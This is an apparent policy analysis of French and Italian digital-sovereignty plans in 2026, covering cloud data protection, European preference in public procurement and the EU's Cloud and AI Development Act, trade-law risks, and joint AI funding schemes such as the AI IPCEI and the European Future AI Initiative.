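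Italy's own system is an example of protection in practice. Its agencies sort public data into ordinary, critical and strategic, with stricter rules at each level, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The most sensitive data goes to the National Strategic Hub, four data centres under a consortium majority-owned by public shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can still provide services through the Hub, but the encryption keys stay in Italy, so a company that receives an American order for data should have only scrambled data to hand over.

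This is a sensible compromise, but holding the encryption keys in Rome would not keep an American service running if Washington ordered the company to stop supplying it. At Antibes, France and Italy asked for a mechanism to address "all" the technological risks, which would presumably include an order like the one of 12 June. But the rest of the paragraph is about data, and the governments do not mention the withdrawal of a service, although Anthropic's models were still offline on the day of the summit.

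### A chipmaker with two state shareholders

Ownership may be the surest form of control, and France and Italy already have an example to learn from in STMicroelectronics, one of Europe's largest chipmakers. The company grew out of a merger of Italian and French state-owned firms in 1987. The two states each own half of a holding company that has about 27.5 per cent of STMicroelectronics' shares, by far the largest stake. Neither government can direct the company alone, but both propose members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management.

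The arrangement came under strain in 2025. The Italian government had lost confidence in the chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, who is French, while sales were falling and job cuts were planned. Italy proposed Marcello Sala, a senior economy ministry official, for the supervisory board, which rejected him. Reuters reported that April that Giancarlo Giorgetti, the economy minister, had called the rejection a serious matter and withdrawn Rome's support for Chery. The board stood by Chery, and he kept his job.

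The episode shows that joint ownership works much better for blocking changes than for making decisions. A foreign buyer would struggle to take over STMicroelectronics if both governments objected. But when the company chooses where to cut jobs or build a production line, the Italian government has to consider factories and voters in Lombardy and Sicily, and the French government those around Grenoble. "European" control of the company therefore means continual bargaining between the two governments. Board members also have a legal duty to the company, which limits what either state can demand, even when it is right about the management.

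States accept the bargaining because acting alone seems worse. In the Assemblée nationale's *Délibération Souveraineté numérique* (2026), French and German members of parliament describe national measures as necessary but not enough to compete with the large digital powers. The reasoning is sound, but a country that pools its capacity gives up some of its freedom to decide for itself, and most of these texts define sovereignty as that freedom.

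What a company makes also matters. STMicroelectronics' chips go mainly into cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics. A shortage of them would stop assembly lines across Europe, but they do not replace the processors that train large AI models, so full control of the company would barely change Europe's dependence in AI. Even the headquarters test gives an unclear result, because the company has its legal seat in the Netherlands and its head office near Geneva, outside the EU.

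### The case for open markets

Many European governments think overreacting is the greater risk. Ministers from 14 countries, including Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Sweden, signed the D9+ declaration in Luxembourg on 8 June 2026. France, Italy and Germany did not sign it. The signatories agree that Europe should reduce its critical dependencies, but warn against "a narrow EU-only vision" and want strategic partnerships with trusted countries. They would favour European suppliers to the public sector only where competitive European products exist.

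There is a good economic argument behind this position. A company that has to use a more expensive or less capable service becomes less competitive. Urso and Le Hénanff point out that every industry uses digital technology. The cost of restrictions would therefore spread as widely as the risk of disruption. Small countries with few technology producers would bear that cost without gaining many of the jobs. Restrictions could also provoke retaliation from the United States, which still supplies most of what Europe would need during the transition.

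The usual reply is that trust between governments can disappear faster than a customer can change supplier. The directive reached Anthropic four days after the Luxembourg declaration, and it came from Europe's closest technological partner. Some of the demand for independence also comes from customers, who have no obvious interest in shielding European producers. Four associations of business users, Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE, ask for AI that runs on European computing infrastructure and is not subject to extraterritorial laws in their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty*. But the American share of the cloud market suggests that their members often buy American services anyway. Either the European alternatives are not yet good enough, or most customers do not value independence enough to pay for it.

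The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. France and Germany also reject isolation and promise to work with trusted partners, while the D9+ ministers also want European companies to win more public contracts. They differ over timing. The D9+ ministers would support a European supplier once it can compete, whereas France and Germany hope to create a "virtuous circle" in which early demand helps suppliers become competitive. The open-market states are in a strong position to insist on their version because the 14 that signed in Luxembourg are enough to block a law in the Council, although the declaration does not bind them to vote together.

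## European preference in buying and funding technology

European preference lets governments use their spending to help European technology firms before they are fully competitive. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on goods, services and building works, or 15 per cent of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*.

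European preference can be more or less strict. The strictest form limits who may bid, as when a city that needs a new payroll system accepts offers only from companies based in the EU. A content quota applies to the product instead, so any company may bid to supply a fleet of buses if, say, 60 per cent of the buses' value comes from Europe. The mildest form gives European offers a few extra points, or a notional discount, when officials compare bids. *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, finds all three forms in the procurement rules that the Commission proposed in September 2026. Governments can also attach preference to grants, for example by funding only research that a company will turn into products in Europe.

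### The industry declaration of 3 March

Urso and Le Hénanff offer no scheme of their own in the May declaration. They refer to the approach that Urso had agreed with Sébastien Martin in Rome two months earlier, in a text mainly about cars, steel and chemicals. Martin and Urso signed it the day before the Commission was due to adopt its proposal for the Industrial Accelerator Act (IAA), a regulation meant to increase manufacturing in Europe. They wanted the IAA to include "Made in Europe" requirements that would reduce risky dependencies, keep more value added in the EU and promote jobs and growth. They proposed five rules for designing them:

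1. Governments should use the requirements only in some strategic industries, and in a targeted, proportionate, gradual and evidence-based way.
2. The requirements should match what European producers can already supply, to avoid distorting markets or pushing up prices, and the EU should review them periodically.
3. They could apply to public purchasing, EU funding from 2028 to 2034, national support schemes and EU laws for particular sectors, as long as they do not harm European industry.
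4. Content from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should count as European. Content from selected trusted partners could count too, in limited cases.
5. The criteria should be clear, uniform and easy to apply, so that they do not burden companies or public administrations.

The ministers put three groups of products first: cars; net-zero technologies such as batteries and solar panels; and energy-intensive products such as cement, aluminium, steel and chemicals. Semiconductors and critical medicines were to follow. The ministers did not mention software, cloud services or AI in this part of the text, although their list of later products was open-ended.

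Under the declaration, content from outside the European Economic Area could count as European only in public purchasing, and only for certain products and services essential to economic security. The partner country would also have to open its own market to European firms "both in law and in practice" and contribute tangibly to the EU's competitiveness, resilience and economic security. A British battery might therefore count as European when a city buys buses, but probably not when a government subsidises private cars. The words "in practice" matter because a country can sign a trade agreement and still give nearly all its contracts to local firms.

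The second rule does the most to contain costs, but it also limits what the policy can achieve. If European factories can make a tenth of the batteries that carmakers need, a quota of a tenth keeps those factories busy but gives investors little reason to build another. The periodic reviews could raise the quota, so investment in new factories depends largely on whether investors expect them to.

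The Commission's proposal covers the same broad groups. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), lists the proposal's key sectors as energy-intensive industries, net-zero technologies and the automotive industry, and its target as raising manufacturing from 14.3 per cent of EU GDP in 2024 to 20 per cent by 2035. *Made in EU rules cover concrete and cars, not software* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the quotas start low, at 5 per cent for concrete and 25 per cent for aluminium. The overlap is not evidence that the two ministers influenced the text, which had already gone through several revisions. *Brussels to adopt ‘Made in Europe’ act after another rehash* (Van Den Hove and Busvine, 2026) reports that the Commission put off for six months the decision on which friendly countries to include.

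Martin and Urso also asked for European preference in grants from the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for the EU's 2028–2034 budget to support industrial projects from research to production.

### From steel to software

In paragraph 23 of the May declaration, Urso and Le Hénanff apply the March approach to digital technology. They accept a discussion of European preference, provided it follows "a strictly industrial policy approach" and is "proportionate, gradual and evidence-based". They add that it "should not be construed as protectionist", which is guidance on interpreting the policy and does not limit it. In paragraph 24 they are open to a framework for key strategic sectors "including digital technologies".

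The declaration leaves out most of the detail from March. The ministers dropped the word "targeted" from the list of adjectives and did not repeat the rule about existing supply, the periodic reviews or the conditions for partner countries. Their reference to the March approach may cover all of these, but the supply rule would be awkward to carry over. It would keep the preference small by limiting it to the present capacity of European cloud companies, and the ministers' main complaint is that those companies are too small.

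The larger gap is that the declaration does not make clear which digital services count as European. Customs officers have long experience of deciding where goods such as steel originate, but a cloud service may combine code from Seattle, processors from Taiwan, engineers in Dublin and a data centre outside Milan. The ministers give two objectives that suggest different tests. Fostering technologies and services "providing value in Europe" suggests counting jobs and research, while reducing dependencies suggests asking who could switch the service off.

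### A ministry buys cloud services

Suppose a ministry wants to move its benefit records to the cloud and receives three bids. One is from a European-owned firm that writes most of its own software, one is from the European subsidiary of a large American cloud company, and one is from a European company that runs American software under licence. France has two companies of the third type. S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence and electronics group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. All three bidders promise to run the service from data centres in the EU with local staff.

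| Test | European-owned firm | American company's subsidiary | European company with American software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Qualifies | Fails | Qualifies |
| Place of work | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Value created in Europe | Mostly qualifies, though it buys foreign chips | Partly: wages stay, most profits leave | Partly: wages stay, licence fees leave |
| Immunity from foreign law | Qualifies, unless it does substantial business in the United States | Fails | Mostly qualifies on access to data, fails on continued supply |

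The place-of-work test is useless because every serious bidder can pass it. The ownership test is clear and easy to check, but under it the licensee counts as fully European even though its software is American. The value test depends heavily on what officials choose to count. If they count local jobs, the American subsidiary could beat a small European firm that employs 200 people.

Immunity from foreign law comes closest to what a ministry should worry about, and it covers both access to data and continued supply of technology. An American court would find it hard to make S3NS hand over French records, because Thales controls the company. But the US government could still order Google to stop supplying updates, as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June. S3NS could presumably keep the last version running for some time, with growing security problems, while the ministry moved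 to another system.

France already applies a test for sensitive data that combines technical requirements with limits on ownership. The test, a qualification from the French cybersecurity agency called SecNumCloud, limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. S3NS, which runs American software under European control, obtained the qualification in December 2025, so the French state accepts this arrangement. Italy's National Strategic Hub is based on a similar compromise.

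The form of the preference can matter as much as the test. Suppose the American subsidiary bids €10 million, the European-owned firm €11.5 million and the licensee €12 million. The ministry awards 60 points for price to the lowest bid and proportionally fewer to the others, up to 30 for quality, and up to 10 for value created in Europe. The subsidiary earns 28 for quality and 3 for European value, the European firm 22 and 9, and the licensee 27 and 6. The subsidiary wins with 91 points, against about 83 for each of the others. If the ministry doubles the weight of European value to 20 points and cuts price to 50, the subsidiary still wins by about half a point.

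If European ownership is a condition for bidding, the subsidiary cannot bid. The European-owned firm then wins under the original weights, and the ministry pays €1.5 million more for a service that its officials rated lower. That may be worth paying to keep benefit records safe, but it would not be worth paying for a museum's website. Extra points therefore have little effect unless governments weight them very heavily. A condition for bidding is powerful, so governments should keep it for contracts where a foreign cut-off would do real damage.

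### The Commission's answer for cloud services

The Commission proposed something close to this division in its Tech Sovereignty Package, published on 3 June, four weeks after the signing in Paris. The package contains two proposed laws and two strategy documents, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. One law would revise the EU's rules on supporting chip production. The other, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, would speed up the building of data centres and set common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services.

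CADA would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the first level requires infrastructure in the EU, and the second also requires demonstrable independence from non-EU countries. The third sets criteria for European ownership, control and staff. The fourth requires full control of the supply chain, free from interference by non-EU countries. Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an independent audit for the others.

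Every public buyer would have to require at least level 1, which the American subsidiary in the example could meet. Each government would also identify the public services that matter for public order and decide which higher level they need, based on the sensitivity of the data and the risks of foreign access and disruption. The Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level. For benefit records, a government might well choose level 3, which would probably leave the European-owned firm and the licensee eligible. The licensee would struggle to meet level 4 because its software comes from the United States. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts only about 1 per cent of public-sector data at that level, mainly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

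A foreign-controlled provider could reach level 3 if the Commission recognised its home country. The country would have to meet six conditions, including adequate protection of personal data and equal access for European firms to its public contracts for cloud services. It must also have no measures that could force a provider to degrade or interrupt its service, and these include sanctions unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. The United States could hardly meet that condition after the order to Anthropic, even though Anthropic sells AI models and CADA's levels are for cloud services. Japan or Switzerland might qualify, and the Commission discussed its plans with both, and with the United Kingdom, before it made the proposal.

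This treatment of partners is more precise than Martin and Urso's March proposal. They also asked for reciprocal market access, but they were thinking of steel and batteries and did not consider whether a partner could switch off a product it had already sold.

Under CADA, public buyers would also apply criteria for "Union added value" when they choose among cloud services and AI systems that meet the required level. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) lists parts designed in the EU and results from EU-funded research as examples. The Commission describes using these criteria as an obligation, whereas Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, describes it as encouraged. The difference may be small in practice, since a buyer could comply by giving the criteria a few points, which would seldom change the winner.

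### Higher prices and weaker products

The best available figure for the cost of European preference comes from solar power, where European products compete directly with cheaper imports. In *The Industrial Accelerator Act Is Too Weak, Not Too Protectionist* (Voet, 2026), the trade unionist Ludovic Voet accepts that European-made solar costs 14.5 per cent more over its lifetime, but argues that the extra money buys resilience, jobs and tax revenue. He was replying to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which wants the EU to scrap European-content rules and the manufacturing target. Voet also thinks delay is expensive, and blames uncertain regulation for the collapse of a planned solar factory at Fos-sur-Mer in southern France that would have created 3,000 jobs.

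A ministry that pays more for European solar panels has less to spend on other things that also employ Europeans, which weakens the jobs argument for European preference. Resilience is a better reason, and it applies more strongly to cloud services than to solar panels. If the exporting country stops selling, a cloud service can stop the same day, while installed panels keep producing electricity.

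The IAA applies only where public money is involved, so its overall cost would depend on how much of each market it covers. Medinilla and Gomà, in *What place for trade partners in the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act?*, estimate that it would cover less than 10 per cent of the EU market for steel, cement and aluminium but more than 80 per cent for electric vehicles. A badly chosen quota for electric vehicles would therefore do far more harm than one for cement.

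Quality is the more serious worry in digital technology. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the new rules could push institutions towards certified providers "that cannot support serious AI workloads". A ministry that wants current AI tools could choose the licensee and get American software under European control, but it would keep part of the dependence the policy is meant to remove. CADA addresses this by requiring higher levels only for important public services, which is sensible as long as governments don't classify every service as important.

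### Trade law and American retaliation

The legal problem is harder than either government has acknowledged. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement. For the contracts it covers, a government may not treat a locally established company worse because it is foreign-owned, or take account of conditions such as local content or local investment. A simple ownership test would therefore be unlawful against the American subsidiary in the example, and awarding points for value created in Europe would very probably be unlawful too.

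The agreement has exceptions for security and for measures necessary to protect public order, which probably explains why the Commission refers to public order so often in CADA. These exceptions make the Franco-Italian position awkward, because Urso and Le Hénanff want digital preference to follow a "strictly industrial policy approach", and the agreement gives governments the least room to act for industrial policy reasons. They presumably chose the phrase to reassure governments that fear a political campaign against American companies, but a security argument limited to sensitive contracts would have been easier to defend in a trade dispute.

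The Commission's proposed Public Procurement Act, which would replace three existing directives, takes the same legal approach. The Commission says public buyers could exclude bidders from countries that have no procurement agreement with the EU. The Commission itself could make European preference compulsory where strategic interests require it, or where a partner breaks a promise to open its own market. China is not part of the WTO's procurement agreement, so European buyers could exclude Chinese batteries and solar panels fairly freely. They would have much less freedom with cloud services, where the dominant suppliers are American.

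The United States could also retaliate against lawful rules. Brussels Signal's *‘Protectionist’ EU cloud rules will curb US Big Tech firm’s access* (2026) reported from drafts of CADA that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could lose access to many sensitive government contracts. In May, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital businesses, asked the EU and the United States to carry out their trade deal and align their approaches to digital sovereignty. The European Parliament gave final approval to the EU's tariff commitments under that deal on 16 June (European Parliament, *EU-US trade*, 2026), and retaliation could put the deal at risk.

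Supporters of preference can reply that the United States has favoured American goods in federal purchasing since the Buy American Act of 1933. This weakens the complaint about fairness but does not reduce the risk. Limiting the strictest rules to a small share of contracts is a better answer, because American companies would keep most of their European business and so have a reason to argue against escalation. This may not work, since a US administration that wanted a dispute could start one over 1 per cent of public data.

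### The missing framework and the unfinished laws

France and Italy do not appear to have produced the framework they were open to defining "in the forthcoming weeks". The *Dichiarazione congiunta* from their Antibes summit returned to the subject but left out both the "strictly industrial policy" condition and the denial of protectionism. This made the wording slightly freer, but the two governments added no criteria. CADA had appeared three weeks before the summit, and they may have decided that a bilateral scheme was no longer worth pursuing.

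France and Italy still described European preference in digital technology as a debate, but they were much firmer about other kinds of spending. At Antibes they promised to work for a "clear and targeted" ("chiara e mirata") European preference in EU funds meant to strengthen strategic autonomy and economic security. They called for quick negotiations on the Industrial Accelerator Act (IAA), with its rules applying to public purchasing, auctions and subsidies, and they supported shared criteria for European preference in defence.

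The IAA was still under negotiation in early December. Germany, Ireland and Finland had argued that it would disrupt trade with China and the United States, according to IO+'s *Industrial Accelerator Act*, and the German economy minister, Katherina Reiche, had called it a "regulatory wasteland". In April, the EU institutions had agreed to aim for a deal by the end of 2026, according to EPRS. The Parliament received a draft report in September, and ministers debated the proposal again on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). As it stood in August, the proposal did not cover engineering software or cloud hosting.

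CADA had made less visible progress. In September Il Sole 24 Ore reported that CADA was under discussion in the Parliament and the Council, and that the Public Procurement Act would add no "Buy European" obligations beyond those in CADA and the IAA. *Tech businesses concerned about EU’s upcoming procurement rules* (Borak, 2026) reported that technology groups were already objecting that the procurement proposal would let authorities favour European suppliers on security grounds. Under the Commission's timetable, governments would have a year from CADA's entry into force to assess their public services, then up to 12 months to move any service that needed a higher level of assurance. A ministry with its benefit records on an American cloud could therefore have about two years after the law takes effect to change provider.

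## Joint projects to bring AI into industry

In paragraph 8 of the declaration, Urso and Le Hénanff promise to support "flagship collaborative projects to industrialise AI technologies" in healthcare, energy and manufacturing. They aim to start in early 2027.

A government that says it is investing in AI may be helping companies and hospitals apply it, for example to find tumours in scans or predict when a turbine will fail. It may also be funding research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or building the supercomputers and data centres that train and run models. An application can cost a few million euros, a frontier model hundreds of millions or more, and the largest data centres tens of billions.

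In paragraph 8, the ministers promise only applications of AI, in three fields that use it, and do not commit to any new model or data centre. The verb "industrialise" is slightly ambiguous, because it could mean putting AI into factories or turning laboratory prototypes into products that a company can sell in quantity. Under the first meaning, public money might go to a steelworks that installs an AI system. Under the second, it might go to the firm that develops the system.

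The ministers do not explain why France and Italy should pursue these projects together. Collaboration makes sense for some projects, such as a system that reads medical scans. Such a system becomes more reliable when its developers train it on scans from many hospitals, and two national health services can supply scans from a wider range of patients than one can. The case for collaboration is weaker for a factory tool that one firm could develop alone.

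### How a joint project gets its money

At Antibes in June, the two governments supported the launch of two European schemes that might be used for such projects, an IPCEI on AI and an "AI Frontier Initiative" (*Dichiarazione congiunta*, paragraph 36). They did not link either scheme to the projects promised in May, or mention the three industries or the starting date again. The IPCEI is the better fit because it helps companies develop products, while the Frontier Initiative is for research.

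Under the Commission's rules, an IPCEI normally needs at least four member states, so France and Italy cannot run one alone. The aid has to pay for research that goes beyond the state of the art, or for the step between a pilot plant and mass production, so a hospital could not use it to buy an existing AI product. An IPCEI therefore suits the second reading of "industrialise" much better than the first.

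Suppose an Italian maker of packaging machines and a French software company want to develop an AI system that adjusts a production line by itself. They would go through five steps:

1. Each government publishes a call for projects, and each company applies to its own government.
2. The governments choose candidates and bring together firms from different countries. The companies have to show that they will really collaborate across borders and that others will benefit too, for instance from published research.
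3. The governments send draft files to the Commission, a stage called pre-notification. Officials question each company about its costs, the novelty of its work and its expected profits, often in several rounds.
4. The governments formally notify the aid. Once the file is complete, the Commission has two months to approve it or open a deeper investigation.
5. Each government signs a grant agreement with its own company and pays in instalments. The money comes mainly from national budgets, since the Commission authorises the aid but does not provide it.

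The third step takes longest, largely because the Commission has to check how much aid each company needs. If the Italian company expects to spend €40 million and earn back €28 million, both in today's money, the project has a funding gap of €12 million, and the Italian government may pay no more than that. A company could justify more aid by forecasting lower earnings, so officials examine the forecast closely.

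France and Italy both took part in four recent IPCEIs, which give a fair idea of the time involved.

| Project | Early political backing | Commission approval | Time between them | States and maximum aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen technology | December 2020 | July 2022 | 19 months | 15 states, €5.4 billion |
| Microelectronics and communications | December 2020 | June 2023 | 30 months | 14 states, €8.1 billion |
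| Cloud computing | By March 2021 | December 2023 | At least 33 months | 7 states, €1.2 billion |
| Health | March 2022 | May 2024 | 26 months | 6 states, €1 billion |

The AI project has reached the third step. On 16 September 2026 the Commission welcomed it as the first IPCEI on AI, with 19 participating states, according to the Cyprus News Agency report *Το πρώτο Σημαντικό Έργο Κοινού Ευρωπαϊκού Ενδιαφέροντος για την AI* (Κωστάκη, 2026). Eleven of the 19 were starting pre-notification for their companies' projects. France and Italy are very probably among the 19, since both had called for the launch in June. The budget will depend on how many projects remain after the Commission's questions, and earlier IPCEIs suggest a total between €1 billion and €8 billion.

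The Commission approved the hydrogen project about 11 months after pre-notification and the microelectronics project after about 18. At those speeds it would approve the AI project between August 2027 and March 2028. It is unlikely to do so by the end of March 2027, because it would have to finish in little more than six months with so many states involved. France and Italy promised at Antibes to support simpler state-aid rules, but any reform would probably come too late for the AI project. Their officials already know the procedure well, as the two countries jointly coordinate an IPCEI on new nuclear technologies.

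A company that has applied for aid may normally start work before the Commission approves it, but must bear the whole cost if the Commission refuses. A large group might accept that risk, but a start-up with a year's cash probably could not.

The governments also have quicker options, any of which could support a few modest projects within months. EU rules let them give smaller research grants without individual approval from the Commission. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, already has a joint programme with Invitalia, an Italian state development agency, and a memorandum of understanding with Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, Italy's state-controlled investment institution.

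France and Italy could therefore realistically announce projects in early 2027 and perhaps start some small ones, but that is too early for a large subsidised programme. Neither government appears to have named any projects by early December 2026.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The research scheme, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), was the first to launch. Seven countries and the Commission launched it at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, and it is to create a non-profit research laboratory. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

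EFAI is almost certainly the AI Frontier Initiative of the Antibes text under a new name. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a "European Frontier AI initiative" driven by France, Germany and the Commission, which was then due to start in late March. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, described the same plan as a non-profit body with public and private backers. EFAI has the same three main sponsors and legal form, and its initials fit both names. If it is the same project, it started about eight months late.

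Germany has a separate scheme with a confusingly similar name, Next Frontier AI. SPRIND, the German federal innovation agency, runs this €125 million competition for companies that might become European rivals to OpenAI, as Euronews (2026) reported in May. EFAI will run its own laboratory, though its founders also hope the research will lead to start-ups.

EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of seed money over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip company. AMD's role is slightly awkward for a project that its founders describe as sovereign AI research, but EFAI would need American-designed chips whoever paid for them.

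The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing a year for five years on GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips in constant use. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' annual contribution. This is generous for a research institute, but the largest American AI companies have been training models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more since 2024.

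EFAI's founders seem to accept that they cannot compete on size. They want the laboratory to pursue research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. According to the launch text, the laboratory will go "beyond large language models", the technology behind today's chatbots. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that early plans gave priority to AI agents, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), physical AI such as robots, and world models. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, which would help a robot pick up an unfamiliar object.

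Some of this research could eventually help Italian and French factories, but it will not provide the projects promised for early 2027. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The member states must first form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which several governments can own and run a joint project. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals.

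Italy is one of the seven founding states, and Urso represented Meloni at the launch. This is a stronger position than Italy had in January, when Bertuzzi named only France, Germany and the Commission as the driving forces. Italy's influence will still depend on how much money and computing time it contributes, where the laboratory places its staff, and how the consortium divides its votes.

Another initiative at the same summit matched paragraph 8 more closely. Macron and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, hosted a coalition of eight large industrial groups that want public and private investment in semiconductors, computing infrastructure and industrial uses of AI. According to Aise's *Urso a Parigi e Bruxelles per il “Tech Creators*, Urso attended with representatives of four Italian companies: the defence group Leonardo, the technology consultancy Reply, the robot maker Generative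 Bionics and STMicroelectronics.

Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) names the French AI company Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW among the eight and says their projects could yield up to €150 billion a year, though companies asking for public support have good reason to estimate generously. Still, a consortium in which Airbus or BMW supplies the factories and Mistral supplies the models is a more plausible way to bring AI into manufacturing than a new research laboratory. It would also do more for Franco-Italian cooperation if some of the four Italian companies joined.

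### What France and Italy can contribute

France is ahead of Italy in AI models. Mistral is a European leader in large language models, according to DW, and investors led by the Dutch machine maker ASML valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Italy has no developer of comparable size, though it has smaller ones such as Domyn in Milan, which makes models for banks and other regulated businesses. The French side would therefore often supply the model in joint projects, and Italy would rely less on American companies but more on a French one.

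Italy's strength is manufacturing, where it ranks second in the EU after Germany. It has thousands of specialised firms that make machine tools, packaging equipment, medicines and car parts, and they hold production data that AI developers would struggle to get elsewhere. But many of these firms are small and have no staff who could run an AI project, so a programme that served only national champions would miss much of Italian industry.

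Their public funding is hard to compare because the two governments count different things. Urso said in June that Italy had set aside more than €1 billion for start-ups through Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. He probably meant the fund in Italy's 2025 AI law, which buys shares in companies and also covers cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. In July 2025 France announced a smaller plan, closer in purpose to paragraph 8, with €200 million to help ordinary businesses use AI. The €109 billion that Macron announced in February 2025 consists mainly of private investors' plans for data centres.

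Both countries have powerful public supercomputers. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys such machines jointly with member states, has procured 12 of them, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). They include Alice Recoque in France, one of Europe's first two exascale systems, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Italy's Leonardo, in Bologna (unrelated to the defence group), has about a quarter of that speed. It has almost 14,000 GPUs, so the time promised to EFAI would use more than four-fifths of its yearly capacity. But the chips date from 2020, and a new one can do several times as much work in an hour.

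A shortage of computing power is unlikely to hold back the projects in paragraph 8. A company that wants to adapt an existing model to its own machines may need only a few dozen GPUs for several weeks. EuroHPC oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and small companies free support and access to supercomputers, and France and Italy each host one. Advice from such a centre may help a small manufacturer more than a new data centre would.

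Frontier models need far more computing power, so the EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026 and gave consortia until 12 November to bid, according to Digitalic's *Gigafactory AI, l'Europa apre il bando da 30 miliardi* (2026). The first sites should be running within 18 months of the award, so even if EuroHPC chooses the winners at the start of 2027, the deadline would be mid-2028.

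Much of the €30 billion investment advertised for the AI gigafactories is uncertain. More than €20 billion of it is private money that the Commission only expects. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the other €10 billion is the public funding on offer, but part of this depends on an EU budget that governments are still negotiating. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been firmly committed in July and that the chips would be American. France and Italy should not plan on the gigafactories' capacity for their joint projects, wherever the sites are.

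France is also pursuing AI research with Germany. DW reports that the French institute Inria and the German centre DFKI were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre, with offices in both countries and work starting within months. France and Italy make a vaguer promise in the Antibes declaration, to support structured dialogues between their scientists on priorities such as high-performance computing and quantum technology.

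### Adoption or frontier models first

Money and engineers are limited, so governments have to choose between helping industry use AI and building frontier models in Europe. Urso and Le Hénanff put adoption first in May. A month later at Antibes, their governments supported both goals without ranking them.

The best argument for adoption is that most of the economic benefit of a general technology comes from using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued from the history of earlier industrial revolutions that the countries that gained most were those that spread new technology through the whole economy, even when others had invented it. AI could still spread much further in Europe. In April 2025 the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* said that adoption in the key sectors of the economy had only just begun. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20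 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. In Italy the share was about 16 per cent, double that of the year before.

Europe can also afford adoption. A budget of €100 million could fund dozens of industrial projects, and if half failed, the rest would still be useful. The same sum would cover a small part of the cost of developing one frontier model, which an American or Chinese model might surpass within months.

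Supporters of frontier research reply that a company which relies on someone else's model can lose access to it. CFG lists data theft, restrictions on service and poor terms of trade as the dangers of depending on American or Chinese providers. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June was one such restriction. The danger grows with adoption, because a hospital that has reorganised its radiology department around AI cannot return to its old methods in a day, as it could if it had only tried AI on a few scans.

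They also say that Europe has to start now. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model is growing 3.5-fold a year, and warns that entry will soon be unaffordable. On 30 November the EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, told Euronews that there was "no time to waste" waiting for others.

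Rising costs do not fully support CFG's case for entering early, because Europe would have to keep spending more to stay in. If a leading model cost €1 billion in 2027, one would cost about €12 billion in 2029 at that rate, and EFAI's budget could not keep up for even two years. EFAI makes sense only if European researchers find a method that needs less computing power, or a field such as robotics in which American companies have a smaller lead. That is a reasonable bet for €1 billion, but governments should expect that it may fail.

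Money may not be the only obstacle. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, SPRIND believes that European researchers with good ideas also lack the computing power, technical support and legal help to turn those ideas into a working laboratory. If so, a well-run institution could achieve more than would be expected from its budget.

Much of the disagreement is about how good a replacement model has to be. If a factory can keep running on a European or open-weight model that is a year behind the best, Europe needs only a few competent suppliers and companies that can switch between them, not a lead at the frontier. But if companies using the second-best model cannot compete with those using the best, adopting AI without a European frontier model leaves Europe exposed.

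For fault detection, energy forecasting and reading scans, the first case seems more likely, because these tasks depend heavily on specialised data and a good model is often enough. The ministers' emphasis on adoption is therefore sensible for the three industries they chose. It would be safer if they required each funded project to work with at least two models from different suppliers. This would add a little to the cost of testing, and France and Italy could require it in their own grants without waiting for the Commission.

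## The objections to the EU's proposed telecoms law

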